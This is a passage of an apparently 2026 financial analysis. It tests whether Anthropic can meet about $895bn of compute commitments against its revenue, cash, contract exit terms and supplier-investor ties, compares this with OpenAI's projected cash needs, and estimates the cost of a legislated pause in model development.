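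According to Dina, TechCrunch expected the fall to be temporary. Nolan also reported that Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute as its own leased chips arrive in dedicated data centres. But if SpaceX is the main short-term supplier, Anthropic's bill for short-term compute will rise before it falls. At $3.1bn a month, SpaceX alone will cost Anthropic $9.3bn a quarter, almost as much as all its compute cost in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic cannot leave either agreement before April 2027.

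If the rest of its compute still cost $4.9bn a quarter, Anthropic would need about $24bn of revenue in the first quarter of 2027 to keep earning $1.72 for each dollar spent on compute, and almost $30bn to return to $2.08. Sacra estimates that its revenue run-rate at the end of October was equivalent to $20bn a quarter. At its recent pace of growth, Anthropic could well reach $24bn by then, but a return to $2.08 looks unlikely.

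### OpenAI's claim that revenue follows compute

In January 2026 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, argued that the company's revenue had grown in step with its compute. She measured compute in gigawatts of data-centre power and revenue at its annualised rate.

| | Compute | Annualised revenue | Revenue per gigawatt | Extra revenue per extra gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2bn | $10bn | |
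| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6bn | $10bn | $10bn |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | $20bn | $10.5bn | $10.8bn |

On these figures, the marginal return was as high as the average, so growth had not yet made additional compute less productive. Friar said that OpenAI would have grown faster with more compute. OpenAI had to rent servers at short notice in 2025 because demand exceeded its forecasts, so a shortage of compute probably held back some sales.

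But three years of data can't show that compute caused the revenue. Growing sales also let a company order more compute, and better models could have increased both. Any two quantities that roughly triple every year will appear to move together. OpenAI's revenue for 2025 was $13.07bn, well below the annualised $20bn, but its average capacity over the year must also have been below 1.9 gigawatts.

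A gigawatt is also a poor unit for comparing years. New chips do much more computing with the same power than old ones, so steady revenue per gigawatt means OpenAI was earning less for each unit of computing. Customers may have benefited through cheaper tokens, longer answers and more free use.

Friar's comparison leaves out what a gigawatt costs. On Epoch AI's figures, a gigawatt of new chips has a capital charge of about $9.1bn a year at 10% over five years. The data centre, paid off over ten years, would add about $1.7bn a year. The total is nearly $11bn a year before electricity and staff, slightly more than the $10.5bn of revenue that OpenAI earned per gigawatt. New capacity would therefore have to earn more than the 2025 average to be a good investment. OpenAI's existing fleet may still have covered its cost, because its older chips probably cost less per gigawatt.

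The investor Tunguz estimates a similar cost for Anthropic, $10m to $15m a year per megawatt, but much higher revenue, $50m per megawatt in 2026. The revenue figure is hard to reconcile with the prospectus. At $2.08 of revenue per dollar spent on compute, the same cost range implies only $21m to $31m per megawatt across Anthropic's whole fleet. Tunguz may have divided revenue by only the capacity that serves customers. Even $21m to $31m is two to three times what OpenAI earned per megawatt in 2025.

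OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $50bn in the autumn of 2026, two and a half times the 2025 figure. If its compute tripled again, to 5.7 gigawatts, average revenue per gigawatt would have fallen from $10.5bn to about $8.8bn. The 3.8 gigawatts added during the year would have brought in an average of $7.9bn each, well below the almost $11bn that a new gigawatt costs.

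## Testing whether a developer can meet its commitments

The invented company reports an operating loss of $1.5bn a year, but $3.0bn of its costs is depreciation on hardware it has already paid for, so its business generates $1.5bn of cash a year. Suppose it has $2bn in the bank and has ordered $4bn of new chips, payable in twelve months. It will have $3.5bn when payment is due, so it will need another $0.5bn. It could pay for a $3bn order without raising money, even though it reports a loss.

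Whether a developer can meet its commitments depends on when payments are due, how much cash it has, how much more it will collect from customers, and which contracts it can exit. Anthropic has disclosed enough for outsiders to apply this test to it.

### What Anthropic owes, and when

In its amended prospectus of 2 November 2026, Anthropic put its commitments at about $895.4bn, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Rijo notes that this includes contracts signed after the end of September. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), $69.8bn is due by the end of September 2027, $447.5bn in total by the end of 2030, and the rest by 2045.

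| Period | Payments due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8bn | $69.8bn |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7bn | $116bn |
| 2031 to 2045 | $447.9bn | $30bn |

Payments will probably be much higher than the $30bn average in the early 2030s and much lower in the 2040s, because the biggest cloud contracts end between 2033 and 2036.

The total also leaves out Anthropic's agreement to buy more computing on Google's chips for delivery between 2028 and 2031, for which it expects to pay $125bn to $150bn. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic excluded this order from its table of commitments because the price depends on how much capacity arrives and on what terms. If Anthropic paid for it evenly from 2028 to 2031, its average commitment for October 2027 to December 2030 would rise from $116bn a year to between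 $145bn and $151bn.

### The money it has

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 proposed nine days earlier in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The offering raised $81.3bn, the most in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Dina's *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (2026) reported that a private sale of shares and the banks' option to sell extra ones brought the total to $119.5bn. About $2bn of that went to the co-founders, who sold some of their own shares.

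*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $95.6bn of cash and $36.3bn of short-term investments before the listing. Adding the company's share of the money raised in the listing gives about $249bn, before the banks' fees. That would cover every committed payment until about April 2029, even with no revenue, provided Anthropic had no other costs. It could also borrow $14.8bn on an existing credit line.

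Anthropic had also used up little of the money it raised earlier. Mowshowitz calculated in October that it still had $131bn of the $141bn it had raised over its lifetime.

Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6bn of cash in the first nine months of 2026. Mowshowitz gives $3.9bn for the first half, which leaves $2.7bn for the third quarter, or about $11bn a year at that rate. This $11bn is what remained after Anthropic had paid for the compute it was already using, so it should be compared only with the increase in compute payments. Compute cost about $39bn a year at the third-quarter rate, and the $69.8bn of committed payments due by September 2027 would raise that by roughly $30bn. If revenue stopped growing, the $11bn inflow would become an outflow of about $20bn.

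### How much revenue the payments require

Third-quarter revenue was $67.8bn at a yearly pace, slightly less than the $69.8bn due over the following year. At that pace, committed compute alone would take all of Anthropic's revenue. The revenue it needs depends on the share it can afford to spend on compute:

revenue needed = yearly payments ÷ share of revenue spent on compute

Anthropic needs revenue of about $140bn in the year to September 2027, and an average of $232bn a year from then until the end of 2030, if compute is to take half of revenue. Compute took 58% of revenue in the third quarter, and at that share the average needed after September 2027 would be $200bn a year.

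The midpoint of the later period is May 2029, 33 months after the middle of the third quarter of 2026. Revenue would have to grow by about 57% a year to rise from $67.8bn to $232bn in that time. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, and by 144% in the quarter before, as Nolan reported. Growth could therefore slow a great deal before compute took more than half of revenue, although it already slowed sharply between those two quarters.

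### Three cases

The cases below start from third-quarter revenue and run to the end of 2030. They assume that:

- Revenue grows, or shrinks, at a steady rate.
- Other cash costs take 30% of revenue. They took about 27% in the third quarter, leaving out pay in shares and the charge for matching employees' donations.
- Anthropic makes the $447.5bn of committed payments, spread evenly within each period, and buys no other compute.
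- It earns no interest and pays no tax.

In the first case, customers' use grows by 60% a year and prices stay the same. In the second, use grows by 20%. In the third, use grows by 60% but prices fall by 40% a year, so revenue shrinks by 4%.

| | Growth continues | Growth slows | Prices fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, year to September 2027 | $92bn | $76bn | $66bn |
| Average yearly revenue, October 2027 to December 2030 | $272bn | $114bn | $61bn |
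| Committed compute as a share of that average | 43% | 102% | 192% |
| Cash gained or used by the end of 2030 | +$235bn | −$136bn | −$263bn |

Anthropic would run out of cash only in the third case, in the autumn of 2030. In the second, it would have about $113bn left at the end of that year, even though committed compute would have cost more than its entire revenue since late 2027. If revenue never grew again, it would use about $246bn, nearly everything it has. It would then still owe almost $450bn, so having cash left at the end of 2030 would not make it safe.

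The $235bn gain in the first case is too high, because a company growing that fast would need more compute than it has ordered. If the company spent half of its revenue on compute from October 2027, the gain would be about $171bn.

Anthropic's revenue needs to grow by about 38% a year to cover its commitments without drawing on its savings. It has recently grown much faster than that. Sacra estimated that Anthropic's run-rate at the end of October was equivalent to $20bn a quarter, already above the first case's revenue of $19bn for the last quarter of 2026.

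Falling prices are the bigger danger. A 40% yearly fall is much steeper than any in Anthropic's accounts so far. The $600m of price cuts and discounts in the third quarter lowered revenue by 3.4%. Repeated every quarter, cuts of that size would lower prices by about 13% a year. If use grew by 60% a year at the same time, revenue would grow by 39%, almost exactly the break-even rate. Open-weight rivals could easily push prices down faster than 13% a year.

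Cheaper computing would help Anthropic less than it would help its rivals. If new chips halved the cost of a token, a competitor that rented them could halve its prices, while Anthropic would still owe the same minimum payments under its old contracts. It might get more tokens for the money, but it would have to find customers for them.

### Which contracts Anthropic can leave

Anthropic's largest contracts differ widely in how easily it can end them.

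| Supplier | Amount | Period | Ways out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | A serious breach by Google that it fails to fix |
| Amazon | At least $110.0bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | A serious breach by Amazon that it fails to fix |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | November 2026 to June 2033 | A breach by Microsoft, or capacity it has not delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5bn | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, from January 2027 on one agreement and March on the other |

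The first three contracts total $276.2bn, about 31% of the $895.4bn. If Anthropic bought only $100bn of computing from Google over the contract's life, it would still owe the other $21.3bn, subject to adjustments. Sean calculates that the three minimums average about $34bn a year, half of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue.

Anthropic has much more freedom to leave the SpaceX deal. At the full rate of $3.1bn a month, it would owe about $22bn from December 2026 to June 2027, and could be out of both agreements after that. If the $895.4bn includes the whole SpaceX deal, leaving early would cut the total by nearly $100bn. But SpaceX can leave on the same terms, and would be most likely to do so when chips were scarce.

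AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) classifies $441.7bn of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable and another $218bn as partly cancellable. Its total for Anthropic, $671.5bn, is well below the company's own total, so these figures are incomplete, but they suggest that Anthropic would find it hard to avoid paying about two-thirds of the money.

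Anthropic can postpone some of its rent to Broadcom, which leases it chips and has agreed to accept up to $42bn of notes in place of payment, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic adds the 9% annual interest to the debt each quarter instead of paying it in cash, and the rate rises to 13% if it issues the notes during a period of breach. At 9%, $100 of rent postponed for five years would grow to $156. That is expensive for a company with $249bn in the bank, so Anthropic has little reason to use much of the $42bn unless its finances get worse.

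Anthropic could also reduce the cost by reselling spare computing capacity, but the public versions of the contracts are heavily redacted, so it is unclear how much it could resell. The price would depend on why it had spare capacity. If its customers had moved to OpenAI, OpenAI would probably want the chips, but if customers everywhere were using less AI, other developers would be trying to sell capacity at the same time.

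Suppliers might also agree to new terms. Sean points out that Amazon's contract with Anthropic makes up about 19% of the roughly $578bn of signed orders that Amazon's cloud business had yet to fulfil. A supplier could lose more by insisting on full payment and bankrupting Anthropic than by agreeing to wait.

### How freely its customers can leave

Many of Anthropic's customers can cut their use, or leave, with little or no notice. Kahn reports that the company has been offering discounts to customers that sign multi-year deals with fixed minimum spending. Even so, its contracted revenue at the end of September was $13.8bn, only about a fifth of what it has to pay suppliers over the following year. Anthropic says in its prospectus that to pay for its commitments "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

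Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September, according to Rijo. This means that the customers it had a year earlier, including any that had since left, were together spending about nine times as much as before. But they could cut their spending just as quickly.

Losing one or two customers would probably not put the payments at risk. About 250 customers had each brought Anthropic more than $10m over the previous twelve months, and more than 1,900 had each brought in over $1m. Even with these counts, though, Anthropic could still earn a fifth of its revenue from two very large customers.

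Anthropic depends on Google, Amazon and Microsoft for much of its computing, and cloud marketplaces, mainly theirs, brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. All three also own shares in Anthropic and buy its models themselves. A dispute with one of them could affect Anthropic's costs, sales and access to funding at once.

### Suppliers that are also investors

Google bought about $10.0bn of Anthropic's shares under an agreement in March 2026, and Amazon about $5.0bn under one in April. Both have agreed to provide more. Zinner sets out the conditions:

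| Supplier | Further finance | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Up to $20bn, until December 2030 | Revenue targets and terms of other compute agreements |
| Amazon | Up to $15bn, in steps of $5bn | Compute capacity milestones |
| Broadcom | Up to $42bn | Only in place of rent on its chips |

Google's $20bn falls by up to half if it used its option to buy shares alongside the public offering.

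Critics argue that such deals hide risk. A supplier can invest $10bn in a developer, get the money back as payment for computing, and report it as revenue. The sale looks like evidence of demand, although the supplier's own money paid for it. These links are also hard to trace in the accounts. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with the filings of its suppliers and investors, and found that both parties named each other in only four of 18 relationships. Akamai, a cloud company, disclosed a commitment of about $11.6bn from Anthropic, but Anthropic's prospectus does not name Akamai. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes also differed by $15.7bn.

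Some of the debt may not appear on Anthropic's balance sheet. In June, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reported that a chip-leasing deal of about $36bn, apparently the one whose interest rates Epoch AI described, was meant to keep the debt off Anthropic's books. Anthropic still has to pay the rent, so anyone testing its finances should look at its total commitments instead of its reported debt.

The opposing argument is that the supplier and the developer share the risk in these deals. A supplier that owns shares in the developer loses money if the developer fails, and the developer doesn't have to repay money it raised by selling shares. Amazon also provides its funding as new capacity arrives, which is when Anthropic's payments rise.

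The critics' circular-money argument is fairly weak for Anthropic, because most of the money it owes Google and Amazon will have to come from customers. The $15.0bn that the two companies invested in the spring is about 6% of the $231.3bn that Anthropic has to pay them, and the further $35bn would raise that to only 22%. But Anthropic may not get this funding when it most needs it, because Google can defer its funding if revenue misses the targets. Anthropic says it has exceeded such targets in the past, and it had drawn none of the $20bn by the end of June.

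### OpenAI's projected cash needs

OpenAI is in a weaker position. The Financial Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI expected negative free cash flow of $278bn from 2026 to 2030, or about $56bn a year on average. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, less its capital spending. The forecast already includes the revenue OpenAI expects to earn, so if revenue grows more slowly than forecast and costs stay the same, the shortfall will be larger.

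The forecast is consistent with OpenAI's recent results. The company's operating loss was $10.9bn in the third quarter, or about $44bn a year at that rate, although not all of that loss was cash spending.

AIStockWire counts $730.4bn of signed computing contracts for OpenAI, including about $300bn with Oracle and $250bn with Microsoft. The total is nearly 15 times OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $50bn. Anthropic's total in the same count, $671.5bn, is about eight times its October run-rate. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms, so it may have to pay the full $730.4bn, or it may be able to leave contracts that Anthropic could not, in which case the comparison is too harsh on OpenAI.

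Anthropic's $249bn is close to the total that OpenAI expects to use over five years. Anthropic could therefore get through several bad years without new investors, whereas OpenAI's plan needs outside money even if it meets its own forecasts. Investors have been willing to fund OpenAI so far, so this need does not mean it will fail, but its ability to pay depends much more than Anthropic's on whether they stay willing.

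### What investors doubted in November

Anthropic's shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, then fell below it on 24 November. At $82.78 a share, the company was worth about $1.5tn, roughly 40 times its sales over the previous twelve months (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). Peter Andersen, a fund manager, said the shares had "probably" been overpriced at first, like most new listings.

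Part of the fall had little to do with Anthropic. Investors were selling AI shares around the world, and Dina lists worries about Nvidia's role in supporting the industry's finances and about new limits on data centres after the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections. But Apple's plan for its own AI agent threatened Anthropic more directly, and Anthropic's shares also did not rise when AI stocks rallied on 23 November.

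Anthropic's share price is a poor test of whether it can pay its suppliers, because the company could pay every bill and still be a bad investment at a valuation of $1.5tn. A 38% growth rate would cover its commitments but bring its 2030 revenue to only about $237bn. Before the public filing, PitchBook estimated that a valuation of $965bn would require 2030 revenue of $345bn to $450bn.

A lower share price would matter if Anthropic needed to raise more money. At a valuation of $1.5tn, it could raise $100bn by increasing its number of shares by about 7%. At $500bn, it would have to increase them by 20%. Its share price would probably be lowest after a slowdown in revenue, when Google could also withhold its funding and spare computing would be hard to resell. Several of Anthropic's protections could therefore fail together, which is the sceptics' strongest argument.

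The optimists' best evidence is the $249bn, most of which is cash that Anthropic has already collected. Three brokers also began covering the shares with positive ratings and price targets of up to $150, but those targets are only forecasts. The commitments are also smaller than some had feared. MarketWatch reports that Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook would lower his valuation of the company from $1.42tn to $1.27tn if its spending on AI resources exceeded $600bn before 2031 and revenue did not keep up. The $447.5bn due by then is well below $600bn, and adding three-quarters of the extra Google order brings the total to no more than $560bn.

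Anthropic can very probably meet its commitments for the next two years, even if growth slows sharply. The early 2030s are much less certain, because by then it will have spent much of its cash unless revenue has at least doubled.

### The cost of delaying a model

Fixed payments also make it more expensive for a developer to slow down. In November 2026 Amodei outlined legislation under which developers would wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. At the average rate for the year to September 2027, between $11bn and $17bn of Anthropic's committed payments would fall due during such a wait. Renting fewer chips in that time would save money if Anthropic rented them all by the hour, but would save almost nothing under its minimum-spending contracts.

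The extra cost is delayed revenue. If growth continues, delaying all of Anthropic's growth by 60 to 90 days would reduce a year's revenue of $92bn by about $7bn to $10bn. This estimate is probably too high, because Anthropic could keep selling its existing models during the wait and might be able to sell the new one too. It could also use some of the idle research chips to serve customers.

Anthropic could afford to lose $10bn from a delay, about 4% of its cash. The same delay would be harder for a developer that depends on raising new money, because it would have to explain slower growth to investors while still paying its bills. Delaying alone would cost either kind of company more, since customers could move to a rival. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic does not intend to slow down on its own and wants any rule requiring a slowdown to apply to the whole industry.
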